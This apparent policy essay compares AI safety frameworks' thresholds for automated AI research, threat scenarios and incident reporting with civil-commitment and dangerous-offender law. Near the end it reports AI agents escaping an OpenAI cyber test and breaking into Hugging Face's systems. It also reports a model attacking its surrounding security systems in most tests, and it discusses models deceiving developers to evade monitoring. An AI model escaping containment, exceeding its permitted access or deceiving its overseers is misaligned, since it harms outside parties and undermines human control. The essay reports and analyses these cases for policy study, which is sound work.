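Models that automate AI research could cause harm indirectly, by speeding up the development of their successors until dangerous capabilities arrive faster than people can prepare for them. Anthropic warns that all the other threats on its list could then develop very quickly. OpenAI is concerned that its oversight methods would no longer be enough to identify new risks, including the risk of losing control of the system.

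A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for automated research when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold measures how much a model helps researchers, much as the biological thresholds measure how much a model helps novices. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's only threshold for automated research are instead based on whether models can replace the researchers, or on how fast the models improve.

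| | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Test of ability | "A superhuman research-scientist agent" | Models that could "fully substitute" for all the company's research scientists and engineers |
| Cost | Not stated | Competitive, meaning "within a factor of 5" |
| Test of speed | One generation of improvement in a fifth of the time | "Double the rate of progress" |
| Comparison | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The expected rate and the fastest extended rate observed, both without significant AI contributions |
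| Duration | "Sustainably for several months" | Not stated for the doubling |
| Cause | The model | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause |

Under each policy, a model reaches the threshold if it meets either the test of ability or the test of speed. OpenAI's test of ability requires an agent better than human scientists but does not specify how many kinds of research it must cover. Anthropic's requires models only to match people, but they must be able to replace its whole research staff. Models that could do the work of only 95 percent of the researchers would not meet this test, but they should meet the test of speed if the remaining 5 percent then got far more done.

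Anthropic's threshold requires the pace of progress to double, while OpenAI's requires a fivefold increase, so a company could cross Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's. OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to its model o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of how long a generation would take at the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the pace of 2024. The two companies also use different baselines. If progress had already sped up for reasons unrelated to AI, a company would have to double that faster rate to cross Anthropic's threshold, whereas OpenAI always compares with 2024.

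### Why doubling progress is different from doubling output

Improvements in AI multiply together, so doubling the rate of progress means squaring each year's gain. In an example from an Anthropic footnote, a company in a normal year might use three times as much computing power and make its algorithms three times as efficient, which together are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power. Twice the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. Merely doubling the gain, to 18-fold, would be worth only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

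Anthropic also distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose that automation speeds up work on algorithms but the company's computing power still only triples each year. To reach an 81-fold gain in a year, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is normally three years of algorithmic improvement. If researchers did twice as much work, and this doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise 9-fold and the total gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half normal years of progress.

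Even that may be optimistic, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, and the easiest improvements may run out first. OpenAI's speed test is even more demanding. If 2024 had brought a 9-fold gain, five times that rate would compound to a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR, which gathered these estimates from informal polls and interviews, found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The employees may have overestimated their gains, but even a much smaller increase in productivity would be consistent with a doubling of the pace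 of progress.

### How close the developers are

Both companies believe that they are getting closer to automating AI research. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that research was moving at least 1.5 times as fast. That minimum was below the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but the estimate had no upper limit.

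According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models had by then reached the top of the company's best task-based research tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had already criticised the company's reasoning about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

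METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work could be slower.

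The cause of the acceleration also matters, because Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase, and the rate without AI would be about 1.2. The current rate is only about 1.6 times that. The calculation is rough, since the causes may not simply add up, but it shows that models can improve twice as fast as before without meeting Anthropic's definition.

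Researchers disagree about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private report. The difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements, so the figures could not settle the question. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' later assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November.

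### Confirming an acceleration in time

A rate can be measured only over a period of time, during which progress continues. If research is moving at twice its normal speed, a company that takes six months to confirm this has already made a normal year's progress. Even more progress would occur before confirmation under OpenAI's test of speed, since three months at five times the pace of 2024 would bring 15 months' worth. OpenAI calls this test a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with the test of ability, a "leading indicator".

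In October 2026, Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, Zinner reports. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Outsiders are likely to notice even later. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models.

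Anthropic's policy partly solves this problem by letting the company act when it will "observe or expect" a doubling. According to Zinner, the company told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Some commitment statutes instead require an overt act, an observable act that serves as evidence of danger and that a court can verify. A developer that relies on a forecast can respond earlier than one that waits for such evidence, but other people have to trust the forecast.

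Outsiders can't currently check much of the evidence on the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Zinner reports that the redactions covered forecasts for future models, and that Anthropic's statement to investors did not specify how much acceleration it expected or when. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company planned to publish its own analysis.

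It is also unclear which model this kind of threshold restricts. One day before the statement to investors, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because a rate describes a series of models and the work of a whole company. Anyone drafting a threshold to restrict release therefore has to specify whether crossing it affects the newest model, the next one or all further development.

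*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people. A legislator who adopted the idea would still have to define the rate being limited and decide how soon a company must measure it. OpenAI's proposal to base thresholds mainly on perplexity avoids part of this difficulty, because perplexity gives each model a score that an evaluator could compare with a fixed level without first establishing a trend. But the score would not show whether people or other AI models had done the research behind the model.

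## Spoken threats and threat scenarios

Commitment statutes and AI frameworks use the word "threat" differently. In a commitment statute, a threat is something a person communicates, such as a patient's statement that he will kill his brother, and it is evidence of that person's intentions. In an AI framework, a threat scenario is a route to harm that analysts describe, such as a small group using a model to make a known chemical weapon. Analysts can write a scenario without evidence that anyone intends to carry it out, because they want to know whether a model would make it feasible.

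### Threats as a ground for commitment

California's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 5300* lets the state confine a person for up to 180 days after an initial 14 days of intensive treatment. One ground is that the person, while in custody for evaluation and treatment, attempted, inflicted or "made a serious threat of substantial physical harm" to someone else. A threat satisfies this ground as fully as an assault does, even if the person has done nothing to carry it out. Legislators last amended the section in 2019, according to a 2026 copy of the code.

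As well as making a threat, the person must present "a demonstrated danger" of inflicting substantial physical harm as a result of a mental health disorder. Under section 5300.5 of the California Welfare and Institutions Code, this finding may be based on the person's present mental condition, assessed in light of their behaviour over the six years before the threat and other relevant evidence. It does not require a criminal conviction.

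Pennsylvania law requires more than a threat. Section 301 of its Mental Health Procedures Act covers people whose mental illness makes them "a clear and present danger" to themselves or others, and it gives three ways to show danger to others. The first is that the person inflicted or attempted serious bodily harm within the past 30 days and is reasonably likely to do so again. The second applies to people charged with violence whom a court found unfit for trial or acquitted for lack of criminal responsibility. The third is that the person threatened harm and "committed acts in furtherance of the threat". The sentence on threats does not repeat the 30-day limit. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania quoted the same wording in *In re S.O.* (2024).

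Pennsylvania's Supreme Court considered what counts as such an act in the case of a patient known as B.W. In September 2018 he told a doctor in Altoona that he would strangle a named co-worker the next time he saw him. He had not contacted the co-worker, fought with him or searched the internet for ways to hurt him. A hospital held B.W. for 72 hours. People committed in this way lose the right to have a gun in the state, and B.W. later asked a court to erase the record, arguing that he had only been "blowing off steam".

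Mundy (2021) wrote for the majority in *In re B.W.* that this third test requires both a threat and an act, since the legislature joined them with "and". She held that stating a specific plan to harm an identified person counts as an act if medical professionals find the plan credible. B.W. had only talked, so a single conversation counted as both the threat and the act. Pennsylvania judges had earlier treated buying a rifle scope and researching methods of suicide as acts, along with one patient's stated plan to jump off a bridge.

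This decision brings Pennsylvania's rule much closer to California's than the wording suggests. The rule probably still excludes vague threats, such as when a patient says he could kill people but names no victim and describes no plan. The State Police had argued that doctors would otherwise have to wait for a patient with a clear and detailed plan to take the first step. That is a good reason to allow an emergency examination, but the decision leaves the word "acts" with little effect. A drafter who wants to require physical conduct has to say so, and Mundy noted that Pennsylvania's conspiracy law does this by requiring an "overt act".

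### When a threat is a crime

Free-speech law limits a state's power to punish threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of Billy Counterman, who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Some implied that he was watching her, and one told her to die. A jury convicted him of stalking, and the prosecution had to show only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

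The justices held that this was not enough. To punish someone for a true threat (a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence), a state must prove that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that they consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. The majority worried that people would otherwise hold back lawful speech for fear of being misunderstood.

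*Counterman* is a criminal case, and the justices did not decide what civil commitment requires. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the speaker meant to carry out the threat, because the fear it causes is already a harm. In a commitment case, the threat is evidence of what the person may do later. Neither the California nor the Pennsylvania clause specifies a mental state. A court might therefore be able to commit someone who is too ill to realise that his words are frightening, even if it could not convict him.

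### Thresholds built on outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 7, 2026) starts from a harm, whereas most frontier safety frameworks start from a capability. Staff first name a catastrophic outcome. Then, with outside experts where appropriate, they write threat scenarios, which are causal routes that may be enough to produce that outcome. Next they identify what a model would need to be able to do, or tend to do, for each scenario to happen. Finally, they test how much a particular model could contribute without safeguards.

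One of Meta's outcomes is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, small cells gain enough scientific ability to succeed at complex chemical or biological work. Capabilities that could enable this include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to explain technical material to non-experts. For security reasons, Meta does not publish the individual steps of its scenarios, so outsiders can't work out exactly what a model has to do.

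A risk must meet four criteria before Meta includes it. First, experts must be able to trace a causal route to the outcome and simulate part of that route. Second, the harm must be catastrophic. Third, the outcome must be impossible to achieve with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, at the stated scale or cost or for the stated actor. Fourth, the effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

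Meta may have revised the text since April. In October 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The approach seems similar. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta assessed the Muse Wonder models in the same three areas (cybersecurity, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control) and against a high-risk threshold.

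The Frontier Model Forum considers outcome-based thresholds a promising compromise between compute thresholds and numerical limits on risk, and a link between capability and risk. Its account of them cites Meta's original 2025 framework. Outcome-based thresholds differ less from capability thresholds than their names suggest, and the main difference is that Meta makes the threat scenario part of the definition. The Forum's biosafety brief describes capability thresholds as identifying capabilities "relevant to a threat scenario", so people who write those thresholds also have a route to harm in mind. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes the company's high-risk threshold as "defined in terms of model capabilities".

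### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

The original framework based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Version 2 replaced this with a broader main test and changed what the company does when a model meets it.

| | Framework of February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | The model could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario |
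| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Response to critical risk | "Stop" | "Develop with mitigations" |
| Areas covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |

Version 2 defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and a substantially contributing one as "a material factor". If a group uses a model to solve a laboratory problem that would otherwise have taken it a year, the model is a material factor in the group's success but may not be an essential one. Version 2 still uses the older phrase in one part of the critical threshold, where a model counts as critical if deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned deployment. A model also counts as critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario.

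Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous". That is fair for the test, since more models will meet it. But the responses are less strict, because Meta can now deploy a high-risk model if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The change for critical models is smaller than the table suggests, because Meta had promised to stop development only if it could not mitigate the risk. Whether the new version is stricter overall therefore depends mostly on how well the safeguards work.

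Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* applies the broader test. The company could not rule out that the model, if deployed publicly without safeguards, could "materially contribute" to Meta's threat scenarios. It therefore rated the model high risk without safeguards, then judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them in place. The same doubt would not have settled the rating under the 2025 test, because a model can contribute materially without being essential.

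### Threats without means and scenarios with a missing step

Suppose a patient in a locked ward says he will shoot his sister but has no gun and no way to get one. In California, the threat could still be serious, and the outcome would depend on whether he presents a demonstrated danger. The code does not mention means, though a court could presumably consider them as other relevant evidence. In Pennsylvania, his doctors might not find the plan credible, even though he has named a victim and a method. B.W.'s case was easier because he needed only his hands to carry out his threat. If a prosecutor charged the patient with making a threat, his lack of a gun would matter less, provided he knew his words might sound threatening.

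A threat scenario reverses this problem. Analysts assume that somebody has the intention and test whether the model would supply the means.

Suppose a model with no access to tools or the internet writes that it will poison a city's water. If a person said this, a commitment clause that accepted any serious threat would cover it. The model's message would be almost irrelevant to a threat scenario about poisoning, because the model can't carry out any of the steps and the message doesn't enable anyone else to. If the model often wrote such messages, it might have a propensity to make threats, which Meta considers separately when it assesses loss of control.

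A scenario can still include writing threats when the threat is the means of causing harm. One of Meta's cybersecurity outcomes is large-scale loss through fraud, extortion and scams. Its scenario includes choosing victims, writing messages, running accounts on several platforms and moving the money. Meta looks for the largest bottlenecks in existing criminal operations and tests whether a model could remove them. A model that only writes convincing extortion letters would therefore matter much more if criminals struggle to write them than if they struggle only to launder the money. By contrast, a prosecutor applying *Counterman* would have to prove the sender's mental state.

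The hardest case is a model that completes every step of a scenario but one. Under Meta's 2025 framework, as quoted by the technology news site Wccftech, the first evaluations checked whether "all of these enabling capabilities are present", and only then did Meta test whether the model could uniquely enable the scenario. Many models that lacked just one of those capabilities might therefore never have reached the second test.

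Under version 2, the same model could be a material factor despite the missing step. For attacks on computer networks, Meta tests whether a model can automate any single step that its analysts consider a current bottleneck, but its example of a high-risk result is a complete attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off any alerts. A model that does everything except avoid detection could meet the first standard but not the second, so evaluators would have to decide which to use.

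The number of completed steps is a poor guide to how dangerous such a model is. Suppose a scenario has five steps and the model always succeeds at four of them. If a group can do the fifth without help nine times out of ten, it has a 90 percent chance of success. If the fifth step is getting a closely guarded material, which the group would manage once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 0.1 percent. Similarly, Meta leaves nuclear weapons out of its current thresholds because it considers access to materials a much stronger barrier than access to expert information.

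### Arguments for and against scenarios

The main argument for scenarios is that they tie capability to harm, whereas a model's high score on a chemistry test does not show that anyone is closer to a weapon. To write a scenario, analysts have to specify who is using the model, what that person already has and what the model would add. These details also help the developer decide where to put a safeguard. Meta argues that outcomes are also a more durable basis for thresholds, because the catastrophes people want to prevent change less than the capabilities of models.

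Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar argument from outside the field. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The article argues that people should examine the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking estimates, because new risks usually resemble old ones and the remedies are less sweeping than expected. Its two writers disclaim any special knowledge of AI and draw on their experience of debates about environmental risk. Their argument supports careful scenarios, but it does not show that analysts can think of all the important ones.

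A model can pass every scenario-based test and still be dangerous in a way that no scenario covers. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that there may be "unknown unknowns". Some gaps are deliberate. The four criteria exclude harms that build up gradually or that people can partly repair, and Meta leaves these to other internal processes. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* examines how companies choose which risks to prioritise, and calls the neglected ones "orphan risks".

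Meta's threshold scenarios also omit AI systems that get past their developer's controls on where they can operate. Meta lists this only as an emerging risk. Yet in the Hugging Face breach, agents violated their instructions and hacked into outside databases, according to Breakthrough Journal.

Meta responds that it holds workshops to find new threat scenarios and reviews its framework at least once a year. These measures help only if someone thinks of a route to harm before a model makes it possible. Drafters of capability thresholds can also overlook a capability, but a threshold for a single capability, such as finding unknown software flaws, can cover many routes.

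Meta's approach to loss of control offers a better reply. The company names two safeguards that would have to fail on many routes to catastrophe, rather than trying to list every catastrophe. These are its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in use. A drafter can use this method wherever many routes to harm share a step, though some harms may have no such step.

The second objection concerns the word "uniquely". If two companies have equally capable models, an attacker could use either, so neither model, read literally, uniquely enables the attack. Both could fall below the threshold even though the attack would be impossible if neither were available. The word can be defended, like a moving baseline, on the grounds that withholding one model protects nobody while the other is available, but this defence has the same weakness in both cases.

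Version 2 mostly avoids the problem by using "substantially contribute" as its main test. Its cybersecurity scenarios also compare the cost or time of an attack with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so the baseline should exclude rivals' frontier models. But Meta defines an uplift study as an experiment whose control group can use "existing AI models". If a rival's model already helps that group as much as Meta's would, the study will show no uplift, and evaluators could conclude that Meta's model contributes nothing. Meta could prevent this by giving the control group only the tools available in the scenarios' baseline.

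## Past offences and past incidents as the trigger

Capability thresholds and threat scenarios can apply to a model that has never harmed anyone. Many laws about dangerous people instead start from something the person has already done. Lawyers call the offence that brings someone within such a law the index offence. A court usually checks the person's record for a qualifying offence first, then decides whether the person is likely to do serious harm in future. The law does not apply to someone without a qualifying offence, however dangerous they may be.

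With this first check, a court confines far fewer harmless people but leaves more dangerous people free. Take again the group of 1,000 people, 50 of them dangerous, and the test that flags 80 percent of those 50 and 10 percent of everyone else. Without the first check, the court would confine 135 people, 95 of whom would have hurt nobody. Now suppose that 30 of the 50 dangerous people and 100 of the other 950 have a qualifying offence. A court that tested only those 130 would confine 34 people, 10 of whom would have hurt nobody. But it would leave 26 dangerous people free instead of 10, mostly because 20 of them had no qualifying offence and were never tested.

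### Lists, descriptions and any offence at all

Drafters can define the qualifying offence by a closed list or by a description, or they can accept any offence at all.

| Law | Qualifying offence | Test of future danger |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State, sexually violent predators | Named sexual offences, and other named crimes if the motive was sexual | More likely than not to commit predatory sexual violence unless confined |
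| England, extended sentences | Any offence in a schedule of violent, sexual and terrorism offences | Significant risk of serious harm to the public from further listed offences |
| Canada, high-risk accused | A serious offence involving violence or danger to others, or a listed sexual offence | Substantial likelihood of violence that could endanger life or safety, or an offence brutal enough to indicate a risk of grave harm |
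| District of Columbia, as applied in 1976 | Any offence, after an insanity acquittal | Danger inferred from the offence; the patient must then prove that he is no longer ill or no longer dangerous |

The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 71.09.020* names offences such as first-degree rape and child molestation. It also names murder, kidnapping, residential burglary and several other crimes, which count only if a court finds beyond reasonable doubt that the motive was sexual. A court can make that finding years later, during the commitment case, so the list alone doesn't settle which offences count.

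A Washington court must predict a narrower range of harm than the qualifying offences cover. Incest against a child is a qualifying offence, but the predicted acts must be "predatory", meaning directed at strangers, casual acquaintances or people with whom the offender formed a relationship mainly to victimise them. A father who is likely to abuse only his own children may therefore fall outside the law despite having a qualifying offence.

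England's Criminal Justice Act 2003 introduced a long schedule of specified offences, which is now in the Sentencing Code. It governs prison sentences, not civil commitment, but the drafting is similar. At first, a judge had to assume that an adult with an earlier conviction for one of these offences was dangerous, unless that would be unreasonable. Parliament removed the assumption in 2008, so the judge now has to assess the danger in every case and treat an earlier conviction as only part of the evidence.

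A list is easy to apply because a lawyer can usually check it against a criminal record, but legislators have to keep it up to date. Canada relies more on description. Under the Government of Canada's *Not Criminally Responsible Reform Act* (2014), a court can declare an adult high-risk after finding them not criminally responsible for a "serious personal injury offence". *Mandatory review of dispositions*, the section of the Criminal Code that defines this term, includes any indictable offence (broadly, one that prosecutors may pursue by the more serious procedure) involving "the use or attempted use of violence", and then lists sexual offences.

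The definition sets no minimum level of violence. A witness told Canadian legislators that it was "overly broad" and would capture people charged with simple assault, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The witness expected defence lawyers to steer such clients away from a mental disorder verdict, even though it might have got them treatment. The test of future danger should screen out most minor cases, but a cautious lawyer would still have to consider the risk.

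Canadian legislators had a narrower definition available. The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) also uses the phrase "serious personal injury offence" for dangerous offenders, a separate category, but there a violent offence must carry a possible sentence of at least ten years. Simple assault carries at most five, so it can meet the broader definition but not this one.

Canada's high-risk rule also lets a court rely almost entirely on past acts. If the acts were brutal enough to indicate a risk of grave harm, the court can impose high-risk status without finding that further violence is substantially likely. But a court must revoke the status once it is satisfied that there is no substantial likelihood of violence endangering life or safety, even if the original ground was brutality.

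The U.S. Supreme Court considered the District of Columbia's rule in *Jones v. United States* (1983). In September 1975 police arrested Jones for trying to steal a jacket, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year. A court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a mental hospital, as the law required after such a verdict for any offence. After more than a year in hospital, he argued that the government should release him or prove in an ordinary commitment case that he was ill and dangerous.

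The justices rejected his argument five to four. The majority reasoned that proof of a criminal act "certainly indicates dangerousness", and that the Constitution does not require violence for commitment. It added in a footnote that thefts can turn violent when the thief tries to escape. Jones could ask for release within 50 days and then every six months, but the burden of proof was on him.

That is a great deal to infer from an attempt to steal a jacket. Jones argued that research did not support predicting danger from past acts. The majority replied that courts should defer to Congress where the science is uncertain. The majority also mentioned other evidence, including a report that Jones had a history of attempted suicide. In dissent, Justice William Brennan objected that nobody had tested this evidence under the standard of proof for ordinary commitment. His objection is persuasive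 because the ruling allowed indefinite confinement to begin without requiring the government to meet that standard.

### What *Kansas v. Hendricks* decided

Leroy Hendricks had a record of sexual offences against children going back to 1955. In 1984 a Kansas court convicted him of taking indecent liberties with two 13-year-old boys, and he served nearly ten years. Shortly before his release in 1994, the state asked a court to confine him under its new Sexually Violent Predator Act, which it had never used before. A jury found unanimously, beyond reasonable doubt, that he met the Act's definition of a sexually violent predator.

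Hendricks argued that Kansas was punishing him a second time for the same crimes. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument 5–4. It held that the Act used past conduct "solely for evidentiary purposes", to show a mental abnormality or to support a finding of future danger. The Act did not require a conviction or proof of criminal intent, and the state had to prove its case again each year to keep him confined. Because the Court found that the confinement was not punishment, Kansas could also rely on crimes committed before the Act existed.

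"Solely" is too strong, because under the Act the offence is both evidence and a requirement for commitment. Kansas could not have used the Act against an equally dangerous man who had never been charged. A record alone is not sufficient either. The justices wrote that even proof of danger does not ordinarily justify indefinite commitment without another factor, such as a mental abnormality.

Hendricks's case shows why legislators trust records more than clinical opinion. In 1965 a state psychiatric hospital discharged him as "safe to be at large", and he assaulted two more children shortly afterwards. At his trial in the 1990s, a psychiatrist testified for him that nobody could accurately predict a sex offender's future danger. Hendricks's record was a better guide than the 1965 assessment, but he was an unusually easy case because he had offended over several decades and admitted that he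 could not control the urge under stress.

### Charges, attempts and old offences

A drafter who uses an index offence must still decide what kind of proof is enough. Kansas and Washington both cover people "convicted of or charged with" a listed offence, which lets them reach someone who was unfit to stand trial. But a charge proves little by itself. The justices in *Jones* relied on the insanity verdict, which had established the criminal act beyond reasonable doubt, and distinguished an earlier case in which an unfit defendant had never had a trial. Washington deals with this by having the court first decide whether the person committed the act.

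Attempts usually count. Washington counts attempts, solicitation and conspiracy to commit a listed felony, and Jones had only attempted a theft. Someone whose attack failed because the victim escaped is probably as dangerous as someone whose attack succeeded, so a definition limited to completed harm would make the outcome depend on luck.

Drafting is harder for offences committed elsewhere, because another state may define the same crime differently. Washington counts a federal or out-of-state conviction if the offence would have qualified under its own law, so a court has to compare the two definitions. On a literal reading, this clause requires a conviction, so a man charged in Oregon but unfit to stand trial there could fall outside it, although the same charge in Washington would count.

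Washington's statute, *RCW 71.09.030*, sets no limit on the age of the offence. It covers a conviction "at any time previously" if the person is about to leave total confinement. If the person has already been released, the state must also show a recent overt act, meaning an act or threat that caused sexual violence or would make an informed observer reasonably fear it. Legislators added this route for released offenders in 1995, according to the state's public policy institute (WSIPP, 2007).

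Judges later extended the requirement. Prison Legal News' *Washington Supreme Court Requires Proof of Recent Overt Act* describes a 2002 case about prisoners who had served a sentence for a sex offence, been released and then returned to custody for something that was not itself a recent overt act. The state must prove a recent overt act before it can commit them. This makes sense because their time in the community since the offence provides newer evidence of how they behave there.

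### Incidents in AI law

AI laws also define past events, though mostly so that governments hear about them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm;
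- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's definition but sets a deadline of 72 hours. The version passed in 2025 was broader, covering the theft of weights or a model acting without a user's request even if nobody was hurt, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

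The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a wider range of harm. Its signatories promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, as well as serious incidents that involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days for infrastructure disruption to 15 days for some other harms.

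None of these definitions makes an incident a sufficient reason to withhold a model. A developer in California could report a death on time and keep the model on sale without breaking the reporting rule. The European code goes somewhat further, because a serious incident or near miss can require a company to reassess whether its safety framework is still adequate. An index offence has a stronger effect, because it allows a court to consider confining the offender.

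Most of California's definition also excludes attempts. If a model escaped its developer's control and tried but failed to disable a hospital's computers, the event would not count as a loss of control causing injury. It would count only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the last item describes. This is a serious gap because a near miss may be the best warning a regulator gets. However, requiring reports of every failed attempt would produce many trivial ones.

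### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped the test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They reached Hugging Face's internal infrastructure, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test, according to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

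OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

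The incident itself, not a capability threshold, triggered the immediate pause. OpenAI did not determine until August 7 that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and it stated that Astra had played no part in the attack. The causes of the later restrictions are harder to separate. In August, OpenAI cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but it later described the two-week pause as following the incident.

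Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved in the incident because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule triggered by past events is useful because it still works when a developer's advance assessment is wrong, as it was here.

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the intrusion had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. If the company's rules had treated that behaviour as an incident, OpenAI might have stopped the work before anyone outside was affected. But someone would have had to notice the behaviour and recognise its importance at the time.

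The European code fits the event better than California's law does because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. In California, only the item on deception could apply, since nobody has reported a death or injury and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. That item would apply only if the agents deceived OpenAI and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. US legislators introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July in response to the event, according to the Office of Congressman Lieu.

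A trigger based on a criminal charge would have had no effect. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the event to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Even if prosecutors did bring charges, they would be charging the company, because nobody can prosecute a model. The case could also take years, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

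An AI incident therefore lacks the independent proof that a conviction provides, and outsiders depend heavily on what the developer lets them examine. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that it limited them to events between July 7 and July 13, so their review did not cover the weeks in which the behaviour first appeared.

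### Why new models are a harder case

An index offence works as a trigger for someone like Hendricks because he remained the same person for decades while his record grew. A new model has no record on the day of its release. In the example at the start of this section, the first check missed the 20 dangerous people who had no qualifying offence, and it would miss every dangerous new model for the same reason. A rule triggered only by a past incident would also fail to prevent the first catastrophe.

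The usual reply is that a developer has probably built its new model with much of the same data, methods and staff as the previous one, and tested it on the same computers. An incident can reveal a fault in any of these. OpenAI acted on this reasoning when it applied its new controls to Astra, which had not been involved in the incident.

OpenAI's tests show that a successor can behave very differently from its predecessor. The company built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the cyber test and watched whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, whereas Astra never did. Treating Sol's record as Astra's would therefore have been misleading.

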